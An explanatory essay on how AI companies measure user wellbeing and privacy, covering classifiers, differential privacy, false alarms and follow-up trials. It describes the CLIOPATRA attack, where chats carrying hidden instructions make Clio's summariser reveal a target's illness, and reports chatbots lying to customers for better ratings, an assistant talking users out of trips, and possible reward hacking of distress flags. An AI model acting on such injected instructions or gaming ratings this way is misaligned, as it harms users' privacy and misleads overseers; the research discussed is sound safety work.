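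One of the five classifiers labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction in what the user wrote next. By July 2025 good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones, up from about three times in late 2024. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, and 2.7 for technical help. This method gives something like a thumbs-up for far more conversations than users rate themselves, but like other immediate ratings, it can count a grateful reply to bad advice as a success.

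Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers without reading private messages by comparing the classifiers' labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. They report that the two correlate highly. But WildChat's users knew others might read their chats, so they may have held back. A distress classifier could do well on those chats and still miss the ways people express distress in private.

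The team also studied how use varied with education and occupation. An outside vendor gathered this information from public sources for about 130,000 users and held it in a "data clean room", a secure system that runs approved calculations on two sets of records without letting either side see the other's. Each query needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and then from the vendor. The team received results only for groups of at least 100 users, so if the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, they would have been counted in a broader group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

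### Differential privacy

A minimum group size doesn't always protect people's privacy. Suppose a company reports that 41 of 1,000 nurses had a chat that showed distress. Ana, one of the nurses, then deletes her account, and the company next reports 40 of 999. Both groups are far larger than a minimum of 100, but anyone who knows that Ana left, and that nothing else changed, can work out that she was one of the 41.

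Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to whatever a company publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be the procedure that turns a set of chats into a published result, and let x and x′ be any two sets that differ by a single chat. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

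In words, adding or removing one chat can't make any result much more likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. For a simple count, δ can be zero, and the company can add a random whole number k with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). With ε = 1, the chances of publishing each number are:

| Published number | If Ana's chat is in the data (true count 41) | If it isn't (true count 40) |
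|---|---|---|
| 39 | 6% | 17% |
| 40 | 17% | 46% |
| 41 | 46% | 17% |
| 42 | 17% | 6% |

In every row, one chance is e¹, or about 2.7, times the other. Someone who began with a 50% suspicion that Ana's chat was counted could therefore become at most 73% sure, whatever else they know about her. Each further report adds its ε to the total, so two reports with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2.

A company that only wants to publish how many chats show distress could offer this formal guarantee without losing much accuracy, as long as the count is large. Noise of this size rarely changes a count by more than 3, which wouldn't matter if 41,000 nurses were in distress. The definition protects only single chats, and a worried person may have many. To protect all of them, the company could cap each user at 30 chats and make the noise 30 times larger. The count would then typically be off by a few dozen.

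### What Urania gives up

Written summaries are much harder to protect because they can contain anything. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, gives the model that writes them only a little information. It groups the chats with a clustering method that adds noise, then drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of chats in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the summary from those words alone. This second model has no access to the chats, so it can't leak names from them.

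The researchers compared the results with those of a simplified version of Clio on public chats. They varied ε for the clustering and for the keyword counts:

| ε for clustering and keywords | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 10 and 5 | 72% |
| 8 and 4 | 46% |
| 4 and 2 | 27% |
| 2 and 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Summaries also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the chat under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time, but when it scored each system's summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared first. If rare ones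 did, an analyst looking for conversations about self-harm might find none.

The formal privacy guarantee is fairly weak even at the strictest setting. The total ε is 5, including 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list. In the worst case, this could multiply the odds of an attacker's suspicion by e⁵, or about 148, turning a 50% suspicion into 99% certainty. Actual leaks are usually much smaller than the worst case, but the paper's test doesn't establish how much smaller. An attacker trying to detect one sensitive chat scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. With 200 runs for each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

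Google now uses Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for Nano Banana, Google's image generator. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer method and notes that earlier work mostly publishes each attribute separately. With those earlier methods, a company could report how many users seem distressed and how many are students, but not how many students seem distressed.

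### An attack on Clio

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say one would be difficult to apply to descriptions as rich as Clio's. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, each meant to remove private information that the others miss. Private information can still get through if every layer misses it.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to find out what illness they have. The attacker submits dozens of chats that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with the target's chat and the cluster reaches the minimum size. These chats also carry hidden instructions, which lead the summarising model to include the illness in its description.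 The attacker makes a guess only if a published description matches the target:

| Models running Clio | Other chats | Symptoms known | Targets whose illness the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

These guesses were almost always right. The paper's headline figure is 65%, but the last row is closer to how Anthropic uses Clio, with its own models and very large samples. In that setting, the attack exposed only two people out of 100, but the attacker could be sure of both answers.

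The privacy check missed all 163 descriptions from which the researchers had extracted an illness, and it gave more than half of them top marks. The stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. But a neighbour might recognise a 47-year-old man with trouble breathing, even if a stranger would not.

*Urania* leaked less, even with very weak privacy settings. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's guesses were right, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description. Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote *Urania* and so has an interest in this comparison. Fixed labels like OpenAI's should also leak less, since they contain no free text that could mention an illness. Annamalai and colleagues think fake accounts could still push a small group past the 100-user minimum, but they haven't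 tried it.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on who can use Clio. It has since given outsiders more access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies. Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each drew on about 250,000 chats, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, and never received the transcripts. Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit of the pilot, and the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider someone who can both submit chats and read the results, as their attack requires. The audit is decent evidence that the pilot's data is safe from someone who only reads it, but it doesn't rule out this attack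 on a future study.

A formal privacy guarantee limits what outsiders can learn from published results, but it doesn't protect stored chats from a dishonest employee or a hacker.

### Consent

Most people whose chats go through these systems have consented only by accepting the company's terms. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that the company may publish aggregate findings. OpenAI's study, which Harvard's ethics board approved, excluded deleted conversations, users under 18, and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training. Anthropic gives participants in its research interviews a more specific notice that it may combine their answers with summaries of their own Claude use.

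Respecting these choices can bias the results, as nonresponse can in a survey. People who discuss their most painful problems may be the most likely to opt out or delete the chat, so a count of distress would be too low. A user's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the conversation. A daughter who asks about her father's cancer shares his medical history, possibly without asking him. Tamkin and colleagues add that totals can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it, and differential privacy doesn't prevent that.

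### Counting users and acting on one chat

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. For these searches, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic found and banned a network of automated spam accounts this way. Tamkin and colleagues say the company takes no automatic action based on clusters alone, because some accounts in a suspicious cluster may be innocent.

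The same caution would apply to distress. Suppose 1% of 100,000 chats show serious distress, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It flags 900 chats correctly and 1,980 wrongly, which makes distress look nearly three times as common as it is. If the company knows the two error rates, it can correct the total:

(2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%

When the problem is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the company believed that the false-alarm rate was 2.5%, it would estimate the problem's rate at 0.4%. The total is therefore trustworthy only if tests on public chats measure false alarms very accurately.

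Such a correction can't show which 900 of the 2,880 flagged chats involve serious distress. If staff read them all to find out, they would also read 1,980 private conversations with people who were not in serious distress. The assistant could instead suggest a helpline during each flagged chat, without anyone else reading it. About two in three of those suggestions would go to people who didn't need them, but that would do less harm than having staff read those people's conversations.

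## What conversation classifiers show about users' wellbeing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used conversation classifiers to look for loneliness, distress and dependence among their users. In the first large study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed over three million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to affect people's emotions more than text. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 chats, most of their classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats.

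The 25 classifiers are questions that a language model answers about a chat. Five cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If the model finds one of these, it answers narrower questions, such as whether the user expresses affection or the assistant uses a pet name.

The researchers compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, but most of the roughly 6,000 who mainly spoke English rarely or never triggered a typical one. Only the top tenth triggered one regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their chats.

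An average hides differences between users. Suppose 5,400 of 6,000 users trigger a classifier in 1% of their chats and the other 600 in 30%. The average rate across users is 3.9%, which matches neither group, and the 600 account for 77% of the flagged chats if everyone chats equally often. If an update then doubled the rate for 60 of those 600, the average would rise only to 4.2%.

The team also followed power users over time. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, the share of chats with cues stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

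### Mood within a conversation

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million text conversations from April 2025. The researchers removed writing tasks such as stories and blog posts, and kept conversations in which people had an emotional or psychological reason for talking to Claude. These made up 2.9% of the total. Most involved advice about relationships or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The share of users who have emotional conversations could be much higher than 2.9%. For example, if a programmer has a hundred conversations about code each week and one about their divorce, only about 1% of their conversations are emotional.

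For chats with at least six user messages, a model rated the tone of the first three and last three from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that the most common result was no change, and that large changes in either direction were uncommon. This is some evidence against the fear that such chats routinely make people more and more upset.

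The improvement in tone during chats is much weaker evidence that they help. Anthropic points out that people usually describe a problem before they discuss what to do about it. Someone might begin with "he's left me and I can't stop crying" and end with "OK, I'll ring the landlord tomorrow, thanks". Her tone has improved, but she has still lost her partner and may lose her flat. People also tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better an hour later without Claude. The analysis also excludes anyone who gave up in disgust after two messages.

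The model also had instructions to rate tone and ignore the subject, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. That is a reasonable way to measure tone, but it means a chat ending with that sentence would count as an improvement. Relief can also come from bad advice, like the flattery that made participants in Cheng's experiments less willing to apologise. Anthropic doesn't claim any lasting benefit, and it had no data on the same people over time. Someone who feels better after every chat could still be seeing less and less of their friends.

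### Chats that could weaken a user's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm that a cheerful tone might conceal. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

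| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

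Researchers used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. About one chat in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of chats about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

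These are rates of risk. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may be handing over an important decision, or may know exactly what they want to say and just need help with spelling. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of chats, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to the chat to express regrets, which appear in Clio's summaries as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

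The second figure includes only users who recognised the mistake and returned to the same chat to mention it. Many people won't, so Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably underestimates. Regret is an especially unreliable sign of false beliefs because most users who had adopted such beliefs still held them.

The team then examined more than 500,000 chats that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in chats with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in chats where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average in chats where users had acted on Claude's advice and there were signs of regret. This pattern is consistent with people enjoying having their views confirmed and changing their minds only after seeing the consequences.

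The comparison can't establish that users preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how they would have rated different ones. Cheng's randomised experiments, in which flattering advice got better ratings, provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's own training signal was less worrying than raw ratings. When researchers used a standard reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the frequency of such answers changed little, which also means the reward model did little to discourage them.

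### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for users instead of chats. Platformer put the percentages in perspective by applying them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
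| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis anyway. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and it doesn't appear to have published new estimates in 2026.

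### False alarms when the problem is rare

The last section's example of a classifier assumed that 1% of chats showed serious distress. At 0.15%, false alarms are a much bigger problem. Suppose a classifier checks a million users, of whom 1,500 really show signs of suicidal planning. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it catches 1,350 of them. Its specificity is the share of all other users that it correctly leaves unflagged:

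| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

A classifier with 99% specificity would produce about eight million false flags a week across 800 million users. Staff couldn't read all those conversations even if users didn't mind. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

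Missed cases can be far worse than false alarms. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts to parents had failed. Flagging weaker signs reduces missed cases but produces more false alarms. This tradeoff also matters for adults, because OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* announced a feature that lets them choose a trusted contact to notify if they may need support. If only 12% of flags were correct and each one triggered a message, most of the friends and relatives contacted would be worrying about someone who wasn't in the danger flagged.

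OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its published estimates for false alarms. If 0.15% were the uncorrected share of users flagged by a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. With a specificity of 99.85%, every flag could be false. To be 95% confident that specificity is above 99.9%, a company would have to test the classifier on about 3,000 people without the problem and get no false alarms.

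False alarms may also have inflated the count of severe reality distortion in the study by Sharma and colleagues. A cheap model first discarded 93% of the chats as irrelevant, and a better one rated the remaining 110,233. If the better model had wrongly rated 1% of these as severe, that would be 1,102 chats, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 it rated severe in total. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones on 50 chats, but that is too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, because a model with that rate would have about a 60% chance of raising no false alarms in 50 chats.

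The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Getting within one level is easy on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so for everything except severe. Clio's detailed summaries leave little doubt that severe cases exist, but the exact rate is uncertain, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

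A classifier is more likely to wrongly flag people who chat more. If it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each chat, someone with 20 chats a week has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. Counting flagged users would therefore make heavy users look more distressed even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues avoided this by comparing the share of each person's chats that contained a cue.

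### How system cards use these measures

OpenAI now publishes related tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two, one for mental health and one for emotional reliance. Unlike the weekly estimates, these tests measure whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's policies, for instance by encouraging unhealthy attachment, as judged by another model. A good score means ChatGPT replied appropriately, but the user may be no better off.

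OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included both tests among its standard checks and added early measurements from live A/B tests. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared conversations but slightly better with real users, though with low statistical confidence. The two results need not match, because the prepared conversations are deliberately difficult.

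The live results were uncertain because bad replies in sensitive chats are rare. Suppose 100,000 people try each version of a model, and 150 in each group show signs of suicidal planning. If the old version gave bad replies to 15 people in its group and the new version to 20 in its group, that increase of a third could easily be due to chance.

This became important in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company had begun using simulated users who respond to what the model says, because some problems appear only in long conversations. In the self-harm simulations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in live tests and released the model, promising to investigate the difference. If those tests were as small as the one in the example above, they were weak evidence that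 bad replies had not become more common.

The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. It also described a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, because a single message often doesn't reveal what someone intends. OpenAI cautions that the under-18 scores don't indicate how often problems occur in normal use, so they can't substitute for an update to the October 2025 estimates.

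### Whether text is a good sign of wellbeing

A classifier could label every message as a careful human reader would and still be wrong about the person who wrote it. The best check would be to have clinicians interview a sample of users and compare their findings with the labels, but neither company has published such a comparison. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not the users' wellbeing. For comparison, two clinicians who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

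Users' own answers provide somewhat better evidence. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses to a short survey and could compare answers with chats for about 400 people. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more chats with signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. In the randomised trial that accompanied the study, participants who were lonelier at the start also triggered the classifiers more often. So the classifiers do detect some real differences between people. However, the survey covered how people saw ChatGPT rather than how their lives were going, and the 400 had chosen to answer it.

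Phang's study covered only conversations in English. A classifier developed on English chats may miss distress in other languages, or in cultures where people are more likely to mention headaches and exhaustion than sadness. It could also flag "this essay is killing me" as distress. If it caught 90% of distressed users in one country and 45% in another, the second country would seem to have half as much distress, even if the true rates were the same. Companies would need to test the classifier's accuracy in each language before comparing countries.

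A rise in recorded distress could also mean that people trust the assistant more and are more willing to confide in it. In the rated Claude chats, signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more comfortable talking about it, or whether the later users were different people.

Some people tell an assistant things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A survey or a clinician might have missed what was in her chats. But many others use an assistant only for spreadsheets and never mention how they feel. A classifier has no information about their wellbeing, so a company that counts them as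 free of distress is mistaking missing data for evidence that they are well. Data is also missing for people who stop using the assistant, who may have recovered or may be too ill to use it.

### If a company trains a model to lower the count

If a company rewarded an assistant for having fewer chats flagged for distress, the assistant could increase its reward by helping people, but it would be easier to change the subject whenever someone mentioned their feelings. Users would soon stop mentioning them, so the flag rate would fall and the company would lose its best chance of noticing that someone needed help. Williams's booking experiment, in which the model learned to talk people out of their trips, suggests that such evasion is plausible.

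Training on judgements of the assistant's replies is safer, because a user can mention suicide without lowering the score. But the assistant could learn phrases that raise the automated grader's score, such as a line about valuing real friends, without becoming more helpful. OpenAI's results from October 2025 show why human checks matter. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that its automated grader rated as meeting its standards rose from 50% to 97%, a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain much of the gap, but a grader that had begun to pass poor replies would produce a similar gap.

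Surveying random users and keeping some measures out of training would help here, as they would for feeds. If distress flags fell by a fifth while users' own reports of distress stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that users were telling the assistant less.

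## Asking assistant users later and measuring outcomes

Someone who asks an assistant how to deal with a difficult landlord can rate the reply straight away, but they won't know whether the advice was good until they have tried it. Thumbs-up ratings and text classifiers use only what happens in the chat. To learn what happened afterwards, a company has to ask the user later or measure the outcome another way.

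### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train an assistant on delayed ratings without waiting for them. In its main example, a shop customer wants a television with 8K resolution but can't see which models have it, so they ask a chatbot that can. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chat as soon as it ends, so a chatbot that falsely says two of the televisions are 8K can get a good rating. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs before the chat is rated.

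The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the rating. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television is 8K", and U(s) the benefit to the customer if it is true. In simplified form:

immediate rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the chat, and p(s) is the probability the simulation assigns to it. The chatbot can change b(s) by lying.

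Suppose a television has a 10% chance of being 8K, and buying it is worth +1 to the customer if it is and −1 if it isn't. If a chatbot lies and convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, they buy it and expect a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot is honest, they buy nothing and get 0. The lie therefore earns a higher immediate rating. In hindsight, the purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so honesty earns the higher rating. The simulation may be wrong about the television, but lying to the customer can't make it less accurate if the simulator never sees the chat.

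The researchers trained small chatbots this way, with a larger language model playing the customers and giving the ratings. They also calculated a "true utility" for each customer's decision. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product doesn't meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $800 would score 0.8. When one chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, but when it was trained on hindsight ratings, both rose.

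Then 200 real people tried the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service after the chat and again after learning whether anything they had bought met their requirement. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
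| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Shopping is an unusually easy case because whether the advice was good depends on one fact. A simulator has much less information when it has to predict how a user's sister will respond to an apology. The experiment also gave no new information to people who bought nothing. If a chatbot wrongly told them that no television was 8K, their second rating wouldn't reflect the mistake because they would never find out about it. Williams's booking assistant, which learned to talk people out of their trips, could avoid a bad delayed rating in the same way.

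### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge outcomes they have experienced. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

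A delayed rating wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because the programmers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Liang's shoppers, by contrast, could check whether the television was 8K.

The tools have improved a great deal since METR ran that trial between February and June 2025. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

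METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose that programmer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the other nine, the trial would measure no saving.

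Surveys include these people and tasks, but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates put their work at only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one.

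The size of the reported gains is doubtful for several reasons. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The true gain probably lies in the wide range between the trial's lower estimate and the survey's higher one.

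Students can make a similar mistake about how much they have learned. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with AI help scored higher on practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. Only the exam measured what students could do alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then take tests without AI immediately afterward and a week later. The second test can show whether what they learned lasts.

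### Wellbeing after weeks and months

Delayed questions about wellbeing need a comparison group too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups asked for advice about health, careers or relationships from versions of the assistant that differed in how safety-conscious, practical and personalised they were. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions.

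On a five-point scale of how much better the advice had made them feel, people who had followed it scored about one point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so a company couldn't treat it as proof that its advice works. People who follow suggestions may simply be more motivated, or more inclined to say that things went well. Immediately after the chat, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing, and by the follow-up there was no clear difference. Because everyone talked to an assistant, the study can't show whether either kind of chat was better than none.

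People's opinions of an assistant also change as they use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People never found the warm versions more helpful, and a month of talking to them didn't improve emotional or social health. It did make people more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. So a company that tested for only one day would overestimate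 how much people would like the warm version. If it measured demand after a month, it might wrongly conclude that the assistant was benefiting people who had only become attached to it.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close it seemed to them came mostly from repeated use, and much less from whether it had information about them. If a company compares this month's ratings with last month's, some of the difference may therefore come from users getting used to the product.

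*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of voice conversations. The researchers assigned 981 people to nine groups, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended), and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

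*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both the app group and the control group, and only slightly faster in the app group.

In Fang's trial, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may chat more. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the neutral or the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those with text. But voice users spent longer with the chatbot, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use does cause loneliness, comparing people with equal use leaves out any loneliness the voices caused by increasing use.

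In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT.

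Their mood, broader psychological wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. The loneliness result is plausible but not very secure, because people knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main experiment, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Correcting for the difference in dropouts gave similar results. If the finding holds up, ratings of individual replies could not have revealed it, because even an excellent reply can replace contact with another person, as when someone asks an assistant for a recipe instead of phoning their mother.

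The longest of these trials had the most positive result. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI agent trained in the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other half had to wait six months for it. Over those six months, mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations more in the app group, and women in that group were also more likely to see a therapist.

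By then, fewer than one in ten were still using the app. The women had spent only about four hours on it altogether, but had kept up some of the habits it recommends, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines. In a second experiment, longer access raised use by 39% without any additional benefit. A company that judged Mindsurf by retention would have called it a failure. The result doesn't carry over directly to ChatGPT, because Mindsurf has a specific purpose and the women had sought help with their mental health.

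### What became of OpenAI's promise for Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora, a social app for AI-generated videos, in autumn 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to judge the app by how users later felt about it. Most users, looking back over six months, "should feel that their life is better for using Sora" than it would otherwise have been. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the app, according to the passage quoted by Reece (2026). The Decoder pointed out that Sora used much the same personalisation and quick feedback as the apps people criticise for being addictive.

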